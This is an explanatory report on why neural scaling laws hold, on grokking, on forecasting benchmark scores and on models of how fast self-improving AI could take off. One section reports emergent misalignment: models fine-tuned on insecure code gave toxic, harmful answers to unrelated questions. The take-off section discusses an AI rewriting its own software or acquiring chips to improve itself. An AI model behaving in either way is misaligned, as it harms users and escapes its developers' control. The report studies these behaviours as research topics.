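*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or *quanta*, such as continuing a numbered list. It assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that training teaches the most frequently useful skills first. If the k-th skill is useful with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), the loss above the floor is proportional to n^−α for a model that has learned the first n skills. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, this loss also falls as N^−α, where N is the model's number of parameters. The model learns each skill abruptly, but averaging over thousands of skills produces a smooth curve.

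They built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to test whether this can happen. In each subtask, the network had to work out whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. They set α to 0.4, which made the tenth subtask about 25 times rarer than the first. The network learned individual subtasks suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while its overall loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

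For real text, Michaud and colleagues looked at 10,000 tokens that a small language model from the Pythia family predicted well. They grouped tokens if similar changes to the model's parameters would improve its predictions of them, assuming that each group reflected one skill. Loss across the Pythia models had an exponent of 0.083, so group sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.083. They measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They call this roughly compatible with their theory, but the test is weak because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows exponents from about 0.04 to 0.44, which includes both the 2020 law's 0.076 and the corrected 2022 law's 0.348.

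The assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is also doubtful. Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might explain this more simply. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups often don't match any skill a person would recognise, and that the theory leaves out how some skills depend on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

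If the theory were right, a developer who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text could forecast roughly when a model would acquire that skill. The other theories discussed here don't offer such a forecast because they concern only total loss.

### More features than dimensions

The newest of these explanations concerns how a language model stores tokens and concepts. Each one corresponds to a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a model with a width of a few thousand must represent more than 50,000 tokens. The directions therefore overlap, which researchers call *superposition*, and reading one token or concept also picks up a little of the others.

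Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that when a model of width m represents many more directions than it has dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m. The resulting error depends on the square of the overlap, or 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this part of the loss. They tested this on a small network where they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the exponent relating loss to width depended on how common the different features were, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. With strong superposition, the exponent stayed close to 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies.

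They then analysed four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps shrank roughly as 1/m, and the exponent relating loss to width was 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the predicted value of 1, but 1 is outside the margin of error. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew roughly as m^2.52, so a width exponent of exactly 1 would imply a parameter exponent of 0.40. Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.348.

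The match is better than the one the dimension theory achieved for language, but this theory leaves out much of the model. The miniature network has none of the layers that process text, and Liu and colleagues did not study how loss depends on the amount of data. They also can't derive the figure of 2.52, which reflects how developers chose to balance width and depth. Liu and colleagues make a checkable prediction that losses from processing, rather than storage, will become more important in models above about 70 billion parameters, because developers have enlarged those models mainly by adding layers.

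### An exponent calculated from text

The most exacting test so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, but the correlation weakens as n^−β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). Longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the part that remains shrinks as n^−γ. Putting these together gives

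loss above the floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, so training on ten times as much text should remove about a third of the loss above the floor. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They trained models on different amounts of each collection, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range.

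Cagnetta and colleagues adjusted nothing to make the curves fit, which sets this result apart from the earlier ones. But they needed trained models to estimate γ, because counting every long sequence of words directly is not feasible. A developer therefore could not yet forecast the exponent without training anything. The experiments also covered only cases where the useful context was a few tens of tokens long. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can process passages of 100,000 tokens or more, and the researchers leave open whether the theory holds at that scale.

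### Sudden changes during training

A theory of average loss would not necessarily explain how a particular ability forms. The best-studied example of an ability forming is *grokking*, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those pairs right, but its accuracy on the others approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

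The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, combines the two angles, and scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The constant w sets how far the angle turns for each step of 1. At any one value of w, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network adds the scores for five values. Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else from the output lowered it by 70%.

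This let them follow the rotation method as it formed. For about 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation method grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs barely moved. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. This jump was thus the last step of a gradual process. Training included *weight decay*, a constant pull of all parameters towards zero, which favoured rotation because it needs smaller parameters than a memorised table. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this picture of two competing methods also led researchers to predict new effects that experiments confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to handle new examples.

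However, Nanda and colleagues could not have forecast the jump. They knew which five values to track only because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no rule for how far the rotation method must develop before accuracy rises. Simpler signals often come too late. For example, *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the parameters usually drops during or after the change.

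More recent methods give some warning. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a detector on 17 new runs, five of which grokked, but the amount of warning depended on the alarm threshold. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts for individual runs, with calibrated margins of error and a preregistered blind test, though one of the signals it tried failed when retested. It also describes work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who use training settings and text statistics to predict when a language model will form *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Consistent with their prediction, five public Pythia models all formed induction heads after the same number of tokens.

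These are real forecasts of changes inside a network, but the changes are simple and already familiar. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in image, language and molecule tasks and removed it from arithmetic, which shows how much it depends on the training set-up. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that useful features also build up unseen before a sudden improvement in networks that pass through their data only once, which is closer to how developers pretrain language models. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists as an open question how to predict the delay before grokking from the task and the network's design.

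*Singular learning theory*, which builds on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is an attempt at a general account of such changes. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters give the same behaviour, and some solutions survive far more changes to the parameters than others. The theory gives each solution a number λ, which is lower for the more tolerant ones. For an ideal statistical learner that has seen n examples, the favoured solution has the lowest value of

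nL + λ ln n,

where L is its loss. When n is small, a tolerant solution with a higher loss can win. As n grows, the first term grows faster, and the learner switches abruptly to a more delicate solution with a lower loss. Real training adjusts parameters step by step and need not follow this ideal. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* notes that researchers have used the theory's main measurement to identify stages of training after they happened, which is less than predicting them.

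### A result nobody forecast

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did not appear when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

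The educational examples also contained insecure code, so learning to write bad code was not enough to cause the change. The apparent purpose of the code mattered too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training. That can be only part of the explanation, since fine-tuning on secure code was just as narrow and did no such damage. Such explanations also came after the experiment. To prevent the next surprise, a developer would need to know in advance which harmless-looking training data will change a model's behaviour elsewhere, and a scaling law for loss does not predict that.

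### Is a science of deep learning forming?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging, and call it *learning mechanics* by analogy with physics. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information, because researchers can record every parameter and repeat any experiment. One practical success they cite came from theoretical work on very wide networks, which led to a way of setting up models so that the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) stays almost the same as the model gets wider. Developers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, which removes one of the problems that distorted the 2020 scaling law. Simon and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. They also describe present understanding as "primitive" and the training of large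 models as closer to alchemy than science.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much darker conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and use it to support a call to halt development. According to a review in Lawfare, they argue that AI systems are "grown, not crafted" because nobody chooses a model's parameters individually. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* adds that this makes the systems unpredictable and hard to control.

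The two sides disagree less about the present than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that developers cannot infer a model's behaviour from its design. Emergent misalignment supports Yudkowsky and Soares here, as does the effort it took to understand a network that only adds numbers. But growing a model rather than designing it does not make all of its properties unpredictable. Developers can forecast loss across a thousandfold increase in compute, much as a farmer can forecast a harvest without designing the wheat. Nanda and colleagues also showed that people can sometimes fully work out a mechanism that a network learned in training.

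The evidence for learning mechanics is strongest for averages over many predictions, such as loss, and for settings such as the learning rate. Simon and colleagues class a model's capabilities, personality and goals as "psychology", the level furthest from their theory, and expect other kinds of research to connect the two. They hope to settle ten open problems, including the origin of the exponents, within a decade. Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with goals and behaviour, where the evidence currently favours their claim that developers cannot foresee what they will get. It does not show that developers will never be able to, and the progress from a fitted exponent in 2020 to a calculated one in 2026 is a reason not to assume so.

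## Can developers predict what a new model will be able to do?

Developers can forecast a new model's average score over many tasks to within several percentage points, but their forecasts for single tasks are often much worse. Every forecasting method needs an existing test that earlier models can partly pass, so none can predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

### From loss to test scores

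Loss is an average over every token in a sample of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. One model may reach a given loss by predicting names well and another by predicting arithmetic well. In practice, though, loss and test scores tend to move together. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes with the same loss also got similar benchmark scores. A forecaster can therefore predict a model's loss and then convert it into a score, but the conversion requires a separate rule, which has its own errors.

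Multiple-choice tests show how the conversion can go wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a 40% probability. It picks that answer if each of the three wrong ones gets 20%, but if one of them gets 45%, it picks that one and scores nothing. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster must also know how much probability the model will put on each wrong answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence on the wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

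### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI tried to forecast more than loss for GPT-4. Before training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write Python functions. As with its loss forecast, it extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, this time using the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k).

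C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. As an invented example, suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the right-hand side, and that a small model typically solves a problem in 25% of its attempts. Models trained with 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much compute would then typically succeed in 50%, 71% and 84% of attempts.

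OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for only one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

But the method works only for problems that small models can sometimes solve. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, and very low rates are hard to measure. OpenAI therefore fitted its curves to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. It conjectured, but did not show, that the same relation holds for harder problems. The forecasts did not cover abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones a developer would most want advance warning of. OpenAI also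 noted that a larger model occasionally does worse than a smaller one on an individual problem.

Extending a trend from smaller models can predict a change in the wrong direction, as it would have on a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, whatever the outcome. If someone pays $10 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses, the right answer is still yes. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the test first shows the model misleading examples, in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew, perhaps because the larger ones were better at picking up the false pattern, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

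### Do abilities appear abruptly?

A year before GPT-4, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose at about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

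Results on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how easily developers can misinterpret a lack of improvement in larger models. When GPT-3 performed at chance even with 175 billion parameters, the developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

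*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is p^L. The table applies this to a ten-step task and six imaginary models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before.

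| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten steps right | Expected successes in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 11 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 35 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 90 |

Accuracy per step rises by about ten points from one model to the next. On the complete task, however, the first three models seem to make almost no progress before performance appears to jump with the last two. A small test makes the jump look more sudden, because with 100 questions the first two models will probably score zero or close to it. With 10,000 questions they would get about 10 and 60 right, so the improvement would be visible long before the apparent jump.

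Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3 models. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks where many of the reported jumps had been found. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give a point only for a fully correct answer. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

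Wei and colleagues had anticipated this objection and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because some of their jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get right. But multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing, which weakens their reply. It was one of the two rules that Schaeffer and colleagues singled out. When they scored the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to each option instead of the models' final choice, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

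Later experiments give Wei and colleagues better support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with the same kind of probability-based measure. The scores still began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which reviews the dispute as of late 2026, concludes that scoring explains only some of the reported jumps. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

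Chance may account for some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models on addition, varying only their random starting parameters and the random order of the data. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that mostly could not. A developer who trains a single model at each size could see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which group each model fell into. For an ability like this, a developer can at best forecast the probability that the next model will have it.

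Scores can be hard to forecast whether or not the jumps are real. In the ten-step example, accuracy per step improves smoothly, but a forecaster who expects it to be 95% when the true figure is 90% will predict 60% success and see 35%. Strict scoring is also the right choice for many tasks, since a program with one wrong line may not run, which makes its correct lines useless to the user. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six of their tasks improved steadily while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would start to rise.

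### Forecasting from compute

Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores from compute in two steps, first predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this method on models of 36 sizes from 11 families. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score using only the weaker models, and then predicted the scores of the stronger ones. Predictions of average performance over many tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average across a tenfold increase in compute.

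*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* reports an average error of 18 points in predicting performance on individual BIG-Bench tasks. An overall average is easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. Epoch AI could predict performance on more than half of the tasks to within 10%, but its predictions were far off for a minority, especially multiple-choice tasks. Epoch AI also needed data from some models that had already begun to improve at a task, since a curve fitted only to failures gives little indication of when performance will start to rise.

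Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used the loss on a task's correct answers, rather than general loss, as the intermediate step. They fitted both curves to a "ladder" of small models that used about 1% as much compute as the two models they wanted to predict. One of those had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. On four multiple-choice tasks, the predictions were within 2 points for both models. On four others, the average error was about 7 points, even though the researchers controlled the data, design and training of every model.

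### Forecasting from other abilities

Few outsiders can afford to train a ladder of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that other people had already trained. Models from different developers don't lie on one curve, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues assumed that they nevertheless share a few underlying capabilities, and wrote the relation in two parts:

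S = θ log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α))).

S is a model's underlying capability (in the full version, a short list of numbers), and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a model family turns compute into capability, so they differ between families. The constants β and α depend on the task but not on the model.

S comes from scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Across 77 models from 21 families, one number per model accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers per model accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

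The method did well on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They could often predict where scores would rise using only models that scored slightly above chance, whereas predictions from compute alone were much worse. Many earlier studies had only about five models per family, which makes a steep S-shaped curve easy to mistake for a jump. Using dozens of models fills in the gap. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that they still fit. Few other methods in this field have passed such a test.

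Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an *agent*, a model that works through a task over many steps by taking actions and reacting to the results. They fitted the curves to clearly weaker models, and scores on programming tests contributed most to the prediction. Because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's training compute, they had to calculate its underlying capability from its scores on simpler benchmarks, which requires a finished model. A developer could use the method to estimate quickly how a new model will do on tests that are slow or expensive to run. To predict those results before training, the developer would first have to forecast the benchmark scores from compute, and any error in that forecast would carry over into the prediction.

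### How often does task performance follow a simple curve?

Lourie and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of small models to see how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and nearly in a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, some scores got worse with scale, some rose and then fell or did the reverse, some stayed flat and then rose steeply, and some showed no trend or were too noisy to reveal one.

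The text used to measure loss mattered too. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using their scores on a reading test called CoQA. One collection seemed to give better scores at the same loss when they measured loss on ordinary web pages, but the other did when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both groups had used, and showed three where the results looked quite different. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily as loss fell in one group's experiments but moved up and down in the other's, possibly because the groups gave the models different numbers of answer choices.

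This result conflicts with the more optimistic studies partly because they define "predictable" differently. Lourie and colleagues classed a task as irregular if performance stayed flat and then rose steeply, while Epoch AI and Ruan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to such tasks and counted an accurate fit as a success. The 39% figure also comes from a single study's data. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects they drew on may share biases, and that their result concerns present practice and might not hold with better techniques. Even so, it is strong evidence against assuming that a task will follow a simple curve without checking, because the 46 tasks were ordinary ones, not awkward cases the researchers had to search for.

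Lourie, Hu and Cho have since worked with others on a method that assumes no particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to do the forecasting. The network learned from 144 training runs by other researchers, each with scores on 66 tasks at many points during training. From a new run's scores in the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, it predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

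The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and these estimates were well calibrated. The ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time contained it 77.6% of the time. The network also handled unfamiliar kinds of model much better than the fitted curves, whose errors were about four times larger on unfamiliar kinds than on familiar ones.

An error of 2 points is less impressive for scores that vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data gives an error of 3.9 points, and the network reduced this to 2.0. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it reduced the error only from 7.0 to 5.3. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are likely to have. Because the network needs data from the first fifth of a run before it can predict anything, it could help a developer decide whether to continue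 a run but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues also used it to predict which of two training set-ups would end with the higher score, and it was right 76.6% of the time.

### A dated forecast for SWE-bench

Most of these results are back-tests, in which researchers predict scores that already exist. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) instead predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench programming problems.

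They predicted success on the benchmark from a model's release date instead of from compute, using two curves. The first related release date to Elo rating, a score based on people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. The second related Elo rating to success on the benchmark. They chose this approach after testing six methods on 38 older models.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate predictions for two levels of *elicitation*, the effort that goes into prompting a model and equipping it with tools. The distinction matters because the same model had scored 33% in a simple set-up and 62.2% in the best one available. For January 2026, they predicted scores of about 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best, though the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September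 2027.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the last milestone before the target date. Anthropic released the model in November 2025 and reported a score of 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about 4 to 6 points too high. That is good for a forecast made eleven months ahead, when the best score was still in the low sixties. A forecast of no further progress would have been almost 19 points too low.

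The forecast for simple set-ups was much less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, some 20 points above the prediction. The leaderboard tests models with a minimal agent that can do little more than type commands. That agent is not identical to the simple set-up Pimpale and colleagues had in mind, so the comparison is rough. But they had expected a gap of around 30 points between simple and elaborate set-ups, and it had shrunk to about 7, probably because developers had trained into the models much of what outside tools and careful prompting used to provide. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it ignored recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

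### Why post-training and tools make prediction harder

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, after pretraining alone and after the later stages of training. A developer who could forecast the result of pretraining could therefore forecast most of the final model's performance on those exams.

This no longer works for other abilities. Zhang and colleagues studied the best scores that models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, defining "best" as a level that only 2% of models should exceed. They also compared models before and after post-training. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, freshly pretrained models were already close to the best post-trained ones, but they were far below them on difficult mathematics and on following detailed instructions. With 10^24 operations of pretraining, the best post-trained models could reach about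 54% on the mathematics test and 83% on the instruction-following test.

The estimates describe attainable scores, so a particular model may score well below them. On the benchmarks where the estimates held up, the share of newer models that scored above them was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. This does not mean that any model's score was within 2 points of a prediction.

Small experiments can also mislead a developer about which post-training methods will work. Wei and colleagues describe tests in which instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions) made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. A developer who had tried it only at small scale would have dropped a technique that later became standard. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended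 partly on how the model was built. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering also began to help only at around 10^23 operations of training compute.

Developers can sometimes predict how much a technique will help stronger models. Using models no larger than Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Ruan and colleagues predicted how much stronger models' scores on school mathematics problems would improve if the models wrote out their reasoning. They fitted one curve to scores with the technique and another to scores without it, and the distance between the curves gave the expected gain. The method requires test results from a range of models, so it cannot estimate the effect of techniques that have not been invented yet.

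Tools cause a similar problem because people can add them after training. The model that rose from 33% to 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified did so without any change to its parameters. Even if its developer had predicted the first score exactly, it would have underestimated by almost half what customers would soon be able to do with the model. To find out whether a model will be dangerous, a developer has to test it with the best tools available and allow for better ones that people may build after its release.

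## What determines how fast AI could improve itself?

In the standard model of self-improving AI, progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than it increases the difficulty of finding the next one. These two effects may be close to balanced, so small changes in the inputs can turn an explosion into a slowdown. The outcome also depends on how long each improvement takes to feed back into research, a delay the usual equations leave out.

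### Three pictures of take-off

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the most abrupt picture of take-off, illustrated with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron in the pile could split a uranium atom and release more neutrons. The reaction died away when k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was below 1, and kept growing when k was above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, so one more layer was enough to turn a reaction that died away into one that kept growing.

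Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve itself would get a similar return above 1, and he expects one well above 1. Humans invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software or obtain more chips, without waiting for new factories. He also points to evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He has since argued that chimpanzees share most of our brain's design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

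Paul Christiano also expects growth to become extremely fast, but without the jump. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than the most powerful one would already transform the world, and economic growth would speed up before the most powerful AI arrived.

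Christiano calls this a slow take-off, but the name is misleading. Even if world output took four years to double, as in his definition, it would grow 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* likens such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It also discusses an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would call this moderate. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he reserves "slow" for take-offs that last decades or centuries and "fast" for those that last minutes to days.

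The economist Robin Hanson thinks progress depends on many things besides intelligence. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his fifteen reasons to doubt a "local" explosion, in which one small team's AI overtakes the rest of the world within days to months. For example, he argues that better algorithms seem to depend on better hardware, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, and that intelligence is not vastly more useful for research than for other work. He also compares brains to cities and economies, which work well because of many good details rather than one clever plan. The list is very condensed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works it cites support its claims less strongly than the wording suggests.

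Hanson expects rapid growth eventually. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. But he rejects the idea that one project will race ahead of everyone else. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he gives such a scenario a probability far below 1%, partly because it requires an advance that is sudden, broadly useful and secret for a long time, and each of these properties is rare.

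The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti offer a newer version of the input-limited view, arguing that "weak links" restrain growth. Suppose AI did 90% of a research project instantly while the other 10% took as long as before. The project would still take a tenth as long as it used to, however intelligent the AI became. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, so the model is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to transform the economy.

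These pictures differ over measurable quantities. One is lumpiness, Hanson's term for how much of all progress comes from a few large advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that the most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that locomotives improved mostly in small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in 70 years of computing. He said he could change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system, or important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with chimpanzees already provides such evidence.

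Economic output is another way to test these views. On Christiano's view, AI must noticeably speed up growth for some years before the fastest phase, whereas Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its old trend until shortly before the end. The return on self-improvement also matters, and researchers try to calculate it with growth models.

### The standard growth equation

Many recent models of take-off start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives growth. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, sets out the version for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Jones's equation is

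rate of progress = d × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and the rate of progress is how much A rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and d is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.6, for example, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of progress by only 52%, because 2^0.6 is 1.52. The exponent β, which is positive, represents ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

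Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, d × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology improves. If β were 0.5, each doubling of A would cut the growth rate by 29%. Jones suggested that technology has still kept growing exponentially because population growth has increased the number of researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

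AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it produces from a given amount of compute, and let C be the compute that a company devotes to AI research. If AI does all the research, then

L = C × A.

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of progress = d × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = d × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

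If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. But it also makes each further percentage gain harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI does all the work.

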